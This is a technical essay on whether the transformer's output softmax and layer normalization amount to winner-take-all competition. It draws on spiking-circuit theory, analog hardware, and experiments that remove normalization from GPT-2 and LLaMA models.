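$$\frac{r_k}{\sum_j r_j}=\frac{e^{u_k-I}}{\sum_j e^{u_j-I}}=\frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

This is the softmax at a temperature of 1, with excitatory inputs in place of logits. Each spike is a sample from the distribution, much as a language model's next token is a sample from its output distribution.

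Yu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Winner-Take-All as Basic Probabilistic Inference Unit of Neuronal Circuits*, specify the strength of the inhibition. A single inhibitory neuron divides every rate by the sum of the exponentials and keeps the total rate at a constant $\rho$, so neuron $k$ fires at $\rho$ times its softmax probability. *A Soft-Pruning Method Applied During Training of Spiking Neural Networks* uses the same kind of output layer, with a total rate of 200 spikes per second. In that layer, three neurons with inputs 2, 1 and 0 would average 133, 49 and 18 spikes per second, so the neuron with the smallest input still fires regularly.

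The inhibition cancels in the derivation, which makes the competition weaker than the name "winner-take-all" suggests. Raising $I$ lowers every rate by the same factor, so it changes how often some neuron fires but not which one. Similarly, tokens in the softmax compete for shares of a fixed total, but changing one token's logit doesn't alter the odds between two others. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the third logit to 2 changes the probabilities to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first two tokens both lose probability, but the first remains 2.72 times as likely as the second.

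The cortex probably doesn't hold that total exactly constant either. Nessler and colleagues point out that to do so, an inhibitory cell would need access to the membrane potentials of all the excitatory cells, but it receives only their spikes. In their simulations, each spike instead sets off a strong, noisy burst of inhibition that decays. The total rate fluctuates, but each cell's share of it still matches the softmax.

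### The limit of zero temperature

A second derivation starts from the hard maximum. In *The "Softmax" Nonlinearity*, Elfadel and Wyatt write the output of a winner-take-all operation as a list with a 1 for the largest input and a 0 for every other input. Three inputs give three possible lists, one for each possible winner. A list's score is the value of the input it marks with a 1, and the hard maximum picks the list with the highest score.

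They then let the choice become random, as in a physical system at temperature $T$. A list with score $y$ gets a probability proportional to $e^{y/T}$, so lists with higher scores are more likely to be chosen, but not certain to be. The average of the lists under these probabilities is exactly the softmax. On this reading, a graded output of 0.525 and 0.475 is an average over all-or-none outcomes, in which the first candidate wins completely in 52.5% of noisy contests and the second in the rest.

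The ratio of two softmax probabilities is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=e^{(z_1-z_2)/T}.$$

If $z_1$ is larger, the exponent grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero, and the second probability vanishes. For scores of 1.0 and 0.9, the probabilities are 0.525 and 0.475 at a temperature of 1, 0.73 and 0.27 at 0.1, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 at 0.01. The smaller the gap between the leading scores, the lower the temperature must be to produce a clear winner. Tied scores get equal probabilities at every temperature. As the temperature rises, the probabilities of all $n$ candidates approach $1/n$.

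This limit is weaker evidence than it appears, because divisive normalization has a similar one. In the normalization equation, with $s$ negligible and equal pool weights, inputs of 1.0 and 0.9 receive shares of 0.55 and 0.45 at an exponent of 2, but the first share exceeds 0.99 at an exponent of 50. If a hard maximum in the limit were enough to make something a winner-take-all circuit, the normalization equation would qualify too, even though the settled cortical responses it describes are graded.

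### What winner-take-all can compute

Maass (2000), in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*, asked how much a network gains from having winner-take-all as a basic operation. He compared it with threshold gates, simple model neurons that output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. For three or more inputs, he proved that a feedforward circuit of threshold gates needs at least

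$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}+n$$

gates to find the largest of $n$ inputs. The first term counts the pairs, since the circuit needs a separate gate to compare each pair of inputs, and the second term counts the gates that produce the $n$ outputs. For 100 inputs the minimum is 5,050.

He also showed that a single gate that marks the $k$ largest of several weighted sums can replace the threshold operations of a two-layer circuit with one output, apart from a negligible set of inputs. A network with a soft version of this gate can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. The weighted sums need only positive weights, so all the inhibition can take place inside the gate. Maass considers this a better match for cortex than ordinary artificial networks, because at most 15% of cortical neurons are inhibitory and they mostly connect to nearby cells.

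These theorems show that competition can compute a great deal, but they don't directly apply to the output softmax. The soft gate in the last theorem computes its output for each input only from that input's rank, meaning how many of the other inputs are no larger. It would therefore produce the same output for logits of $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(20, 1, 0)$, whereas the softmax gives the first token 0.67 in the first case and almost 1 in the second. Terminology in this literature is loose. In *K-Winners-Take-All Computation with Neural Oscillators*, for example, Wang and Slotine use "softmax" as another name for the rank-based operation.

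Maass also models only the relation between a winner-take-all circuit's inputs and outputs. He considers one set of inputs at a time, so it doesn't matter whether the circuit would need a reset before the next set. Modeled this way, a winner-take-all gate is hard to tell apart from a softmax at a low temperature. But the model leaves out any effect of the circuit's earlier state, which is where the two differ most.

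### Softmax in analog hardware

Engineers have built both operations from transistors. *Winner-Take-All Networks of O(N) Complexity*, by Lazzaro, Ryckebusch and colleagues, describes chips they designed and tested that compute winner-take-all with wiring proportional to the number of inputs. Maass describes the design as using two transistors per input, with inhibition consisting of currents that add up on a single wire.

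Elfadel and Wyatt's circuit for the softmax also relies on a common connection. At low voltages, the current through a transistor grows exponentially with the voltage on its control terminal. If $n$ transistors draw on one source that supplies a fixed current $I_c$, their currents have to add up to $I_c$, and transistor $k$ carries

$$i_k=I_c\,\frac{e^{\kappa v_k/V_0}}{\sum_m e^{\kappa v_m/V_0}}.$$

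The voltages $v$ act as logits, the currents as probabilities, and $V_0/\kappa$ as the temperature. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the manufacturing process, and $V_0$ is the thermal voltage, which is proportional to the chip's actual temperature. A transistor that carries more current leaves less for the others, and the circuit needs no separate component for the division.

*Analog Implementation of the Softmax Function* (Sillman, 2023) describes an analog circuit whose size grows in proportion to the number of inputs and outputs. The breadboard prototype was accurate to within 4.2%, and simulations with two transistor types were accurate to within 1.3% and 0.9%.

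The hardware shows that a physical system can compute the softmax through competition for a limited resource. But the element that Elfadel and Wyatt describe is resistive, so its currents depend only on the present voltages. The shared supply fully accounts for the softmax, without any feedback that would let the transistor with the largest current increase its lead.

### Competition through the training gradient

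Supporters of the comparison can also look at training, where the softmax makes tokens compete over millions of examples. Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, replaced a network's usual squared error with a score based on the probabilities it outputs. He showed that this is equivalent to a method that had already improved hidden Markov models by training them to discriminate between alternatives. Language models train on a score of this type, the cross-entropy. If the next token in the training text is $t$, the loss at a temperature of 1 is

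$$L=-\log p_t=-z_t+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=p_j\quad\text{for every rival},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t}=p_t-1.$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the correct token's logit and lowers each rival's in proportion to the probability that the model gave that rival. If the logits are again 2, 1 and 0 and the second token is correct, a step of size 1 on the logits raises the second by 0.76 and lowers the first by 0.67 and the third by 0.09. The changes add up to zero, and nearly all of the decrease falls on the strongest rival. The probabilities become 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09.

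Training changes the logits by changing the model's weights. The correct token's row in the unembedding matrix moves towards the final vector, and every other token's row moves away from it in proportion to that token's probability. The gradient also travels back through the layers, which learn to produce vectors that separate the correct token from the most likely alternatives. The softmax can therefore affect what the layers compute, even though none of them receives its output directly.

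Part of this competition comes from the data rather than the softmax. Suppose each token had its own yes-or-no probability instead. A training text contains only one next token at each position, so the correct answer for every other token would still be "no", and training would still lower the rivals. With the same logits, training would push the first and third down by 0.88 and 0.50. The softmax makes these pushes depend on one another. As the correct token's probability approaches 1, the push on every rival shrinks toward zero, whereas separate outputs would continue to push down any rival with a high score.

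The gradient does not favour a single winner either. If a context occurs many times in the training text and token $j$ follows it in a fraction $q_j$ of cases, the average gradient on that token's logit is $p_j-q_j$, which is zero when the model's probability $p_j$ equals $q_j$. A context followed by one token 80% of the time and another 20% therefore trains the model towards 0.8 and 0.2. A circuit that silenced the less frequent token would output 1 and 0, and its loss would be very high whenever that token appeared.

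In Nessler and colleagues' spiking model, the neuron that fires strengthens its connections from inputs that were active just before and weakens the others. Neurons that did not fire keep the same connections, although their general excitability declines slightly. After 500 seconds of unlabelled input from four hidden sources, each of four neurons had specialized in one source. Cross-entropy training instead adjusts all the competing outputs at once and requires the correct answer.

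### Two units that inhibit each other

As Xie, Hahnloser and Seung (2000), in *Learning Winner-take-all Competition Between Groups of Neurons in Lateral Inhibitory Networks*, recall, researchers have long known that mutual inhibition can leave a single neuron active once a network has settled. Two units are enough to show how this differs from the softmax. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their activities and $I_1$ and $I_2$ their inputs, and let each follow

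$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=-x_i+\max(0,\;I_i-1.5\,x_j),$$

where $j$ is the other unit. A unit's activity decays unless something drives it. The drive is its input minus 1.5 times the other unit's activity, or zero if the result is negative.

With inputs of 1.0 and 0.9, the activities develop as follows from two different starting points:

| Time | From rest, (0, 0) | From (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.41, 0.28) | (0.03, 0.72) |
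| 5 | (0.93, 0.01) | (0.00, 0.89) |
| Settled | (1.0, 0) | (0, 0.9) |

From rest, both units become active at first, and the feedback between them then widens the first unit's small lead until the second becomes inactive. If the second unit starts at 0.5, the same feedback makes it win despite its weaker input. When the first unit starts at zero, the second wins from any starting value above 0.2.

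The two units could in principle stay active at 0.28 and 0.48, where the decay and the drive balance. But any small increase in the difference between their activities grows, so this balance is unstable, unlike the resting state of Rawat and colleagues' normalization circuit.

The softmax turns the same inputs into 0.525 and 0.475. It has no starting state, so these inputs always produce this output, whatever the model computed before.

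The starting state also matters when an input changes slowly. Suppose the second unit has won and is active at 0.9. It inhibits the first unit by 1.35, so the first unit's input can rise from 1.0 to 1.35 without any effect. Just above 1.35, the first unit becomes active and silences the second. If the first unit's input then falls, that unit remains the winner until its input drops below 0.6. Between 0.6 and 1.35, the winner depends on which unit was active before, an effect called hysteresis. Over the same range, the first unit's softmax share rises smoothly from 0.43 to 0.61 and follows the same curve on the way back.

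### Shared and missing properties

The softmax most closely resembles a winner-take-all circuit in its shared inhibition. One can write the softmax as $p_i=e^{z_i-L}$, where $L$ is the logarithm of the summed exponentials. The same $L$ is subtracted from every token's logit, just as every neuron in the spiking model receives the same inhibition. The softmax also preserves the order of its inputs, while the two-unit network does so from rest but can reverse the order from another starting point.

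In both cases one parameter sets the sharpness. For the softmax it is the temperature, and some spiking models have a direct equivalent. Jonke, Legenstein and colleagues (2017), in *Feedback inhibition shapes emergent computational properties of cortical microcircuit motifs*, multiply the membrane potential by 2 inside the exponential, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. For the two-unit network the parameter is the strength of the mutual inhibition, which is a less close match. With inputs of 1.0 and 0.9, both units stay active if the strength is below 0.9, and at 0.5 they settle at 0.73 and 0.53. Between 0.9 and about 1.11, the unit with the stronger input always silences the other, and above that the outcome depends on the starting state. The softmax has no such thresholds, and at every temperature above zero it resembles the weakly inhibited network, in which both units stay active.

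A winner-take-all circuit does not need hysteresis. Wang and Slotine designed a larger network without it. A global inhibitory neuron suppresses all the others, and its inhibition slowly fades until the neuron with the largest input fires. That spike restores the inhibition before any other neuron can fire. The network finds the largest input within two spiking periods from any starting state, though neurons with equal inputs behave identically. So the softmax's lack of hysteresis would not by itself disqualify it, but the losers in this network, too, do not fire, while the softmax gives every option a nonzero probability.

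Silencing the losers and keeping them silent takes more than the one inhibitory neuron assumed in the softmax derivation. In *Winner-Take-All Computation in Spiking Neural Networks*, Lynch, Musco and Parter (2019) studied how a network can settle on one of several neurons with equal inputs. Their circuit has two inhibitory neurons. When several output neurons fire, both inhibitors respond, and outputs drop out at random. When only one output is left, one inhibitor stays active and keeps the others silent, while the winner keeps firing through an excitatory connection to itself. They proved that, within a reasonable range of settings, no network in their model can do this with one auxiliary neuron. Speeding up the decision and keeping its result stable require different levels of inhibition. The circuit that yields the softmax needs only one inhibitor because no neuron in it ever has to win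 permanently.

The output softmax also has no counterpart to self-excitation, which drives ignition in workspace models. Spiking circuits can use excitatory connections to carry information forward in time. In *STDP Installs in Winner-Take-All Circuits an Online Approximation to Hidden Markov Model Learning*, connections among the competing neurons let the current state influence the next one. A softmax has no connections from its outputs back to its inputs, so any such influence must come from the rest of the model.

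A softmax also differs from a spiking winner-take-all circuit in the time it needs, though this difference is less fundamental. Su, Chang and Lynch (2019) proved in *Spike-Based Winner-Take-All Computation* that any circuit choosing the most active of $n$ random spike trains needs a minimum time that grows with the logarithm of $n$, because it has to collect enough spikes to tell the rates apart. A softmax receives its logits directly as numbers, so it has no such noise to average out.

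Competition in cortex may be softer than in a hard winner-take-all circuit. Jonke and colleagues argue that winner-take-all is the wrong model for one common arrangement in the upper layers of cortex, because several excitatory cells have to fire before the inhibitory cells respond reliably. In their model of 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons, one excitatory spike makes a connected inhibitory neuron fire with a probability of only 0.17. Small groups of cells come to represent different patterns, and when two patterns overlap, both groups can be active together. This resembles the softmax in that the weaker candidates are not silenced, but two groups can both respond strongly, whereas two equally likely tokens can each have a probability of at most one half.

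## The case that normalization only rescales

Those who reject the equivalence argue that layer normalization's division only sets the overall scale of the residual stream that a layer receives. Because it divides every number in the vector by the same positive amount, it favours no feature over another. A short algebraic argument supports this view, and researchers have also tested it by removing the changing divisor from trained models and by training models that never had one.

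### A shared divisor preserves every ratio

Take RMSNorm with all gains at 1, and write $r(x)$ for the root mean square of the stream $x$. Feature $i$ has a direction $f_i$ and a strength $a_i=f_i\cdot x$. After normalization,

$$f_i\cdot\frac{x}{r(x)}=\frac{a_i}{r(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{a_i/r(x)}{a_j/r(x)}=\frac{a_i}{a_j}$$

for any second feature $j$ whose strength isn't zero. Since $r(x)$ is positive, the stronger of two features stays the stronger. The proof doesn't need the features to be perpendicular, and it holds for any positive divisor that all coordinates share, however the model computes it.

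Suppose a three-dimensional stream holds perpendicular features with strengths 3, 2 and 0. RMSNorm outputs 1.44, 0.96 and 0. If a layer then adds the third feature at strength 6, the outputs become 0.74, 0.49 and 1.48. Supporters of the equivalence point to this suppression of the first two features, which fall by almost half, but the first is still 1.5 times the second. The third feature is now the largest because the layer added it at strength 6, and it would be the largest without normalization too.

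LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it divides. Subtracting $\mu$ from every coordinate removes the part of the stream that lies along $(1,1,\dots,1)$, a direction that is the same for every input. If $\bar f$ is the mean of a feature direction's own coordinates, then

$$f\cdot(x-\mu\mathbf 1)=(f-\bar f\,\mathbf 1)\cdot x,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. Centring the stream therefore has the same effect as centring the feature direction once and leaving the stream alone. The direction $(0.6, 0, 0.8, 0, 0)$ has a mean of 0.28 and becomes $(0.32, -0.28, 0.52, -0.28, -0.28)$. Projecting the earlier example $(9,-3,5,1,3)$ onto it gives 5.2, and dividing by the standard deviation of 4 gives 1.3, the strength that LayerNorm left in that example. A feature that lies close to the removed direction loses more than others, so centring can change a ranking of raw strengths. But it removes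 the same direction whatever the text, so it can't pick a winner according to what is active.

In practice, subtracting the mean seems to matter little for language models. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained small GPT-2 models with each kind of normalization, and RMSNorm came within 0.7% of LayerNorm's loss in every comparison. Researchers have been slower to drop the subtraction from vision models. According to *Bug or Feature²*, the classic vision transformer and many image generators still centre their activations.

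The learned gains can be treated like the centring, because multiplying each coordinate by a fixed number is equivalent to reading the stream along a different fixed direction. LayerNorm's bias is an exception to the proof. It adds a constant to each feature's strength after the division, so whether $a_i/r+b_i$ exceeds $a_j/r+b_j$ can depend on $r$. Biases and thresholds in the next layer have the same effect. A defender of the rescaling view would say that the division still only changes the scale, and that the layer's constants and nonlinear units reorder the features.

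*Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) plots the outputs of LayerNorm against its inputs in three trained networks: an image classifier, a speech model and an image generator. The points from each token lie on a straight line, as the algebra requires, and the slope varies between tokens because each has its own divisor. In the deeper layers, the lines from many tokens together form an S-shaped curve because the most extreme inputs come from tokens with large divisors. About 99% of the points lie in the nearly straight middle of the curve.

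Layer normalization divides every feature at a position by the same number, so the division can change the order of feature strengths only between positions. For example, a feature with strength 6 at a position with divisor 4 comes out at 1.5, while the same feature with strength 4 at a position with divisor 2 comes out at 2.

### Where cortex gets its contrast enhancement

Cortical responses can exaggerate the difference between a strong and a weak input. Dividing one neuron's normalization equation by another's shows which terms do this:

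$$\frac{R_i}{R_k}=\left(\frac{D_i}{D_k}\right)^{n}\cdot\frac{s^n+\sum_j w_{kj}D_j^{\,n}}{s^n+\sum_j w_{ij}D_j^{\,n}}.$$

With an untuned pool, both neurons have the same divisor, so the second fraction equals 1 and only the exponent can make the ratio of the responses differ from the ratio of the inputs. In the earlier example of two overlaid gratings, contrasts of 50% and 12%, a ratio of about 4 to 1, produced responses of 0.91 and 0.05, a ratio of about 17 to 1. The squares of the contrasts, 2,500 and 144, are already in that ratio before any division. With an exponent of 1, the same pool and constant would give 0.69 and 0.17, a ratio of about 4 to 1. The squaring therefore produces the imbalance that an experimenter would call winner-take-all, while the division keeps both responses within a limited range.

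RMSNorm's output must be squared to match the divisive normalization equation with an exponent of 2. The next layer of a transformer receives the unsquared output, in which two inputs in a ratio of 4 to 1 keep that ratio. The output softmax does sharpen differences, but through its exponential rather than its division.

A tuned pool can even reverse the ranking of the inputs, which a single uniform divisor cannot do. Let $n=2$ and $s=1$, and suppose two neurons with the same preference each receive an input of 4 while a third neuron with a different preference receives 3. If all three share one pool, with weights of 1, the divisor is 42 and the responses are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.21. If each neuron's pool contains only neurons with its own preference, the divisor is 33 for the first two, which respond at 0.48, and 10 for the third, which responds at 0.90. The weakest input now produces the strongest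 response because no other active neuron shares the third neuron's preference.

The tuned pool may be the less important of the two differences for V1, since Burg and colleagues' model predicted their recordings almost as well with an untuned pool as with a tuned one. RMSNorm has neither feature, so a transformer that needs either must get it from its attention and MLP layers.

### Why engineers added normalization

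The history of normalization gives the rescaling view some support. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) traces that history through the original papers. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015 to make deep networks easier to optimize. In 2016, Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced layer normalization, which removed the dependence on other examples in a batch and became standard for sequences. Zhang and Sennrich introduced RMSNorm in 2019. Each design had to keep activations stable so that very deep networks could train.

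Researchers later studied why normalization helps. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons: normalization steadies the gradients, makes a network less sensitive to its starting weights, adjusts the effective learning rate and smooths the loss as a function of the weights. It does not list competition between contents. Much of the research was on batch normalization, so it applies only partly to transformers.

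Kanavalau and colleagues prove that with the last normalization in place, just before the unembedding matrix, lengthening the final vector doesn't change the logits and so can't lower the loss. Without it, a longer vector gives larger logits, which lower the loss once the correct token has the largest logit. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first token correct, the loss is 0.41. Doubling all three lowers it to 0.14, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. In their experiments, the logits of small models without the final normalization kept growing unless an added penalty held their scale fixed.

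Engineers introduced the divisor for stability, but a model could still use it for something else. Testing whether it does requires removing the divisor.

### Removing the divisor from GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2, after an earlier version of the work by Heimersheim in 2024. They replaced each LayerNorm with

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+\beta_i,$$

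where $\bar\sigma$ is a fixed number, the average standard deviation over many tokens at the moment of removal. With $\bar\sigma$ constant, strengthening one feature no longer shrinks the others, so no suppression through the divisor remains.

Making all the replacements at once damaged the models beyond repair. Baroni and colleagues therefore removed one normalization at a time and trained for a few steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, after each removal so that the loss could settle. They started with the normalizations before the MLP layers, from the first layer to the last. They then removed those before the attention layers, treating the path that decides where to attend separately from the path that carries the content, and finally the one before the unembedding. GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, required 145 removals between step 50 and step 722 of an 800-step run.

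For comparison, they trained ordinary GPT-2 models for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in. The table shows prediction error on OpenWebText, where lower is better. Its last column comes from Kanavalau and colleagues, who used a different method on the same models. They blended each LayerNorm with a fixed scaling and gradually shifted the blend from all LayerNorm to all fixed scaling, in all layers simultaneously.

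| Model | LayerNorm kept | Removed one at a time (Baroni and colleagues) | Faded out together (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

At the XL size, Baroni and colleagues' gap of 0.025 means that the model without LayerNorm gives the correct token about 2.5% less probability on average (a geometric mean). At the Large size, Kanavalau and colleagues' model did as well as the one that kept LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues conclude from these small gaps that LayerNorm can't have a substantial role in language modelling, though they add that the removal is sensitive to its schedule and settings and leaves systematic differences between the models.

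If GPT-2 had relied on the divisor to choose between contents, removing it should have hurt the model's performance far more than it did, unless a few hundred training steps were enough to rebuild the mechanism elsewhere in the model.

### The remaining gap and the rare failures

Baroni and colleagues expected longer training to close the gap, but it stayed roughly constant, and they infer that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit. They link part of this benefit to confidence neurons, which stop working once the divisor is fixed. Defenders of a functional role for the divisor can cite these findings. Confidence neurons do have a real function, but the rescaling view can accommodate it because it concerns how sharp the output distribution is and hardly affects which token is most likely.

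The gap is also somewhat larger on text unlike the training data. On a filtered part of the Pile, a more varied collection, GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm scored 0.086 worse than the original model. It scored 0.065 worse than a version that kept LayerNorm and received the same extra training, since that version also got worse on this text. For GPT-2 XL, the gap between the two retrained versions is 0.017.

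On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the control. Three sequences out of about 10,000 caused the high average. The median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. In those three sequences, the errors began directly after a line break, at characters such as tabs and form feeds that don't occur in OpenWebText. The first error was moderate, but later tokens reached losses as high as 5 million.

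A loss that high requires an enormous logit. The loss on a token is at most the gap between the highest logit and that token's own logit, plus the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 11 for GPT-2. So at the worst token, the correct logit must have been almost 5 million below the highest one. With LayerNorm before the unembedding, the final vector has a limited length, so the logits can't grow like this. The failure shows that dividing by the vector's own size protects a model from unfamiliar input, which is a serious benefit in deployment. We would also expect this protection from an operation that controls scale.

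Removing the divisor does not always cause such failures. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed every normalization from GPT-2 XL, their model's loss on the unfiltered Pile was 2.65, worse than the control's 2.47 but far below 130. Their penalty holds the final vector to one fixed scale, whereas the target of Baroni and colleagues' penalty changes with each batch. This may explain the difference, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

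### Has the regulation moved into the weights?

A harder objection is that those penalties may have trained the weights to do the normalization that the experiment removed. Baroni and colleagues added a term to the training loss that punishes differences in standard deviation between token positions, measured just before the final normalization. The models learned early in training to keep those differences small. If every token has the same standard deviation, dividing by a constant gives exactly the same result as LayerNorm.

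There is evidence for such a shift. In ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first token position reaches a length of about 3,600, almost ten times that of vectors at other positions. In the version without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues saw this change even in runs without the extra loss term, so a constant divisor by itself seems to push a model towards steadier lengths. Without that term, however, the method worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

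The objection weakens the claim that GPT-2 can do without regulation of scale, but it is less clear that it supports the idea that features compete. The penalty applies only to the total size of a vector, not to which features shrink. Keeping that total steady forces some trade-off, because if one of several perpendicular features grows, the sum of the others' squares must shrink. Unlike a shared divisor, weights could shrink some features more than others, which would make the competition more selective than it was under LayerNorm. The prediction errors can't show whether this happens.

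A model that can work without layer normalization may still use it when it is present. In unmodified GPT-2 Small, for example, Baroni and colleagues found that treating the divisor as fixed gives an estimate of an attention head's effect on the correct token's logit that is off by about half.

The remaining limitation is model size. The largest model tested, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters, and the two larger models needed extensive tuning before layer normalization could be removed. Some runs failed when the gradients exploded. Baroni and colleagues found that the training data needed grows more slowly than the number of parameters, which they take as a sign that removal is feasible in larger models. They have not yet shown that it works in a recent model with RMSNorm.

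### Models that never had a pool

Zhu and colleagues tested much larger models by leaving normalization out from the start. Their replacement, Dynamic Tanh, applies a squashing function to each coordinate:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)_i=\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i.$$

Tanh is nearly straight around zero and levels off at $-1$ and $1$. Each Dynamic Tanh layer learns one value of $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.2$, gains of 1 and biases of 0, the vector $(3,2,0)$ becomes $(0.54,0.38,0)$, and $(3,2,6)$ becomes $(0.54,0.38,0.83)$. Unlike in RMSNorm, the third coordinate has no effect on the first two. Features usually spread over many coordinates, so two features can still interfere where tanh has levelled off on a coordinate they share, but Dynamic Tanh doesn't sum activity over the whole stream.

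"Transformers without Normalization" compares RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh in LLaMA models of four sizes, each trained on 200 billion tokens. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, Dynamic Tanh's final training loss was higher by 0.01. At 34 and 70 billion, the two losses were the same to two decimals. At each size, the two versions had the same average score on 15 benchmark tasks. This comparison complements the GPT-2 experiments because no extra loss term held the vectors to a common length. However, the Dynamic Tanh models needed an additional learned scale after the embedding and starting values of $\alpha$ chosen for each model size.

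The learned $\alpha$ closely followed the inverse of the activations' standard deviation, so each layer had learned a fixed scale much like Baroni and colleagues' constant. When Zhu and colleagues kept $\alpha$ but removed the squashing, their image classifiers improved for a while and then diverged, so a network apparently needs some limit on extreme values during training. *SCALAR* (2025) interprets the results similarly, suggesting that the main benefit of normalization may be adaptive squashing rather than the statistics themselves.

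Chen and colleagues then searched for better squashing functions, mostly on images. One of their candidates is of particular interest here:

$$\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{1+x_i^2}}.$$

Rawat and colleagues' cortical circuit settles at the value given by this formula when $s=1$ and the pool contains only the unit itself. The formula has the form of divisive normalization but involves no other unit. With learned scales and shifts, it matched LayerNorm's 82.3% in image classification and did slightly worse in image generation. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a related function from LayerNorm by decoupling the coordinates, and finds that this function treats outliers more like normalization than Dynamic Tanh does.

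Derf, the winner of the search, uses the error function, another S-shaped curve. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, it matched LayerNorm's validation loss of 2.94, while Dynamic Tanh reached 2.97. Both functions fit the training data less well than normalization in every model that Chen and colleagues tested. They suggest that dividing by a value that adapts to the activations helps a network fit its training data, while a fixed function mildly limits overfitting. Normalization therefore does contribute to the fit, but the differences are small and are no evidence that replacing it removes a selection mechanism.

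### Less favourable results from 2026

Verma reports much larger increases in loss. He trained GPT-2 models with 64 million to 3.78 billion parameters on 1 million to 118 million tokens. In the smallest model, Dynamic Tanh lowered the validation loss by 27.3% with 1 million tokens, because it kept the model from memorizing them, but raised it by 18.8% with 118 million. In the largest model, it raised the loss by 27.9% with 118 million tokens, but this was only marginally significant after correction for multiple tests. Two of six runs with a small Llama-style model never got below their starting loss.

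These runs were short, with at most 1.84 training tokens per parameter, whereas Verma gives about 20 as the usual optimum. Tuning probably matters as well. Raising $\alpha$ steadily reduced the penalty in his data-rich runs, and Chen and colleagues, who tuned the starting value of $\alpha$, found a penalty of only about 1% for Dynamic Tanh in a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters. Verma found 12.8% at that size, with 118 million tokens. He regards his results as complementary to Zhu and colleagues' because the training ranges are so different.

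*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) also found Dynamic Tanh fragile. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the variance of the activations rose sharply through the layers at higher learning rates. A modified function kept the variance small, and the model trained stably over a wide range of learning rates. Both 2026 studies used models much smaller than the 70 billion parameters that Zhu and colleagues reached, so they don't overturn that result. They report poor convergence and unstable training, the problems that normalization was introduced to solve. This suggests that developers still use RMSNorm because it works without careful tuning.

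## Does dividing by a shared total make features suppress one another?

The removal experiments show that GPT-2 can work without a changing divisor, but they don't show what the divisor does in a model that has one. The shared divisor preserves the ratios between features, but the layers that read the stream also respond to the features' sizes. If a unit has a fixed threshold, a feature that the divisor shrinks can fall below it and lose its effect on that unit.

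### A uniform division followed by a fixed threshold

Suppose a stream has four coordinates and two perpendicular features, A and B. Each feature has a unit in the next layer that responds only if the feature's strength after RMSNorm exceeds 1.5. A's strength in the stream stays at 3.

| A in the stream | B in the stream | A after RMSNorm | B after RMSNorm | Passes the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
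| 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 1.66 | 1.11 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 1.41 | 1.41 | Neither |
| 3 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | B |

A passes on its own but fails when B is present at strength 4, so B has excluded A. This seems to go beyond what the rescaling view allows because the next layer now computes something different, although B was already stronger than A before the division.

The comparison with a winner-take-all circuit fails in the third row. Such a circuit would settle on one of two equal inputs, through noise or its starting state, but here neither feature passes. The same happens when the inputs are only nearly equal. With A at 3, neither feature passes for any strength of B between about 2.65 and 3.40.

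The reason is that the normalized strength of a feature depends only on its share of the stream's squared length. A feature of strength $a$ in a stream $x$ with $n$ coordinates passes a threshold $\theta$ when

$$\frac{a\sqrt n}{\lVert x\rVert}>\theta,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad\frac{a^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}>\frac{\theta^2}{n}.$$

With $\theta=1.5$ and $n=4$, a feature needs more than 56% of the squared length to pass the threshold. Two perpendicular features can't both have that much, so at most one passes, and possibly neither. Lowering the threshold to 1.3 ensures that at least one passes, but two equal features then both pass.

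The loser also continues to reduce the winner's strength. B alone would have a normalized strength of 2.0, but A reduces it to 1.6 even though A is below its own threshold. This happens because RMSNorm computes the divisor from everything in the stream, whether or not any unit responds to it. In the two-unit circuit with mutual inhibition, by contrast, the loser stops responding and the winner then rises to the full strength of its input.

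The exclusion would be less strict in practice than in the four-coordinate example. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a feature needs only 0.055% of the squared length to pass a threshold of 1.5, so as many as 1,820 perpendicular features could pass together. The threshold would have to be above 45 to let through at most one.

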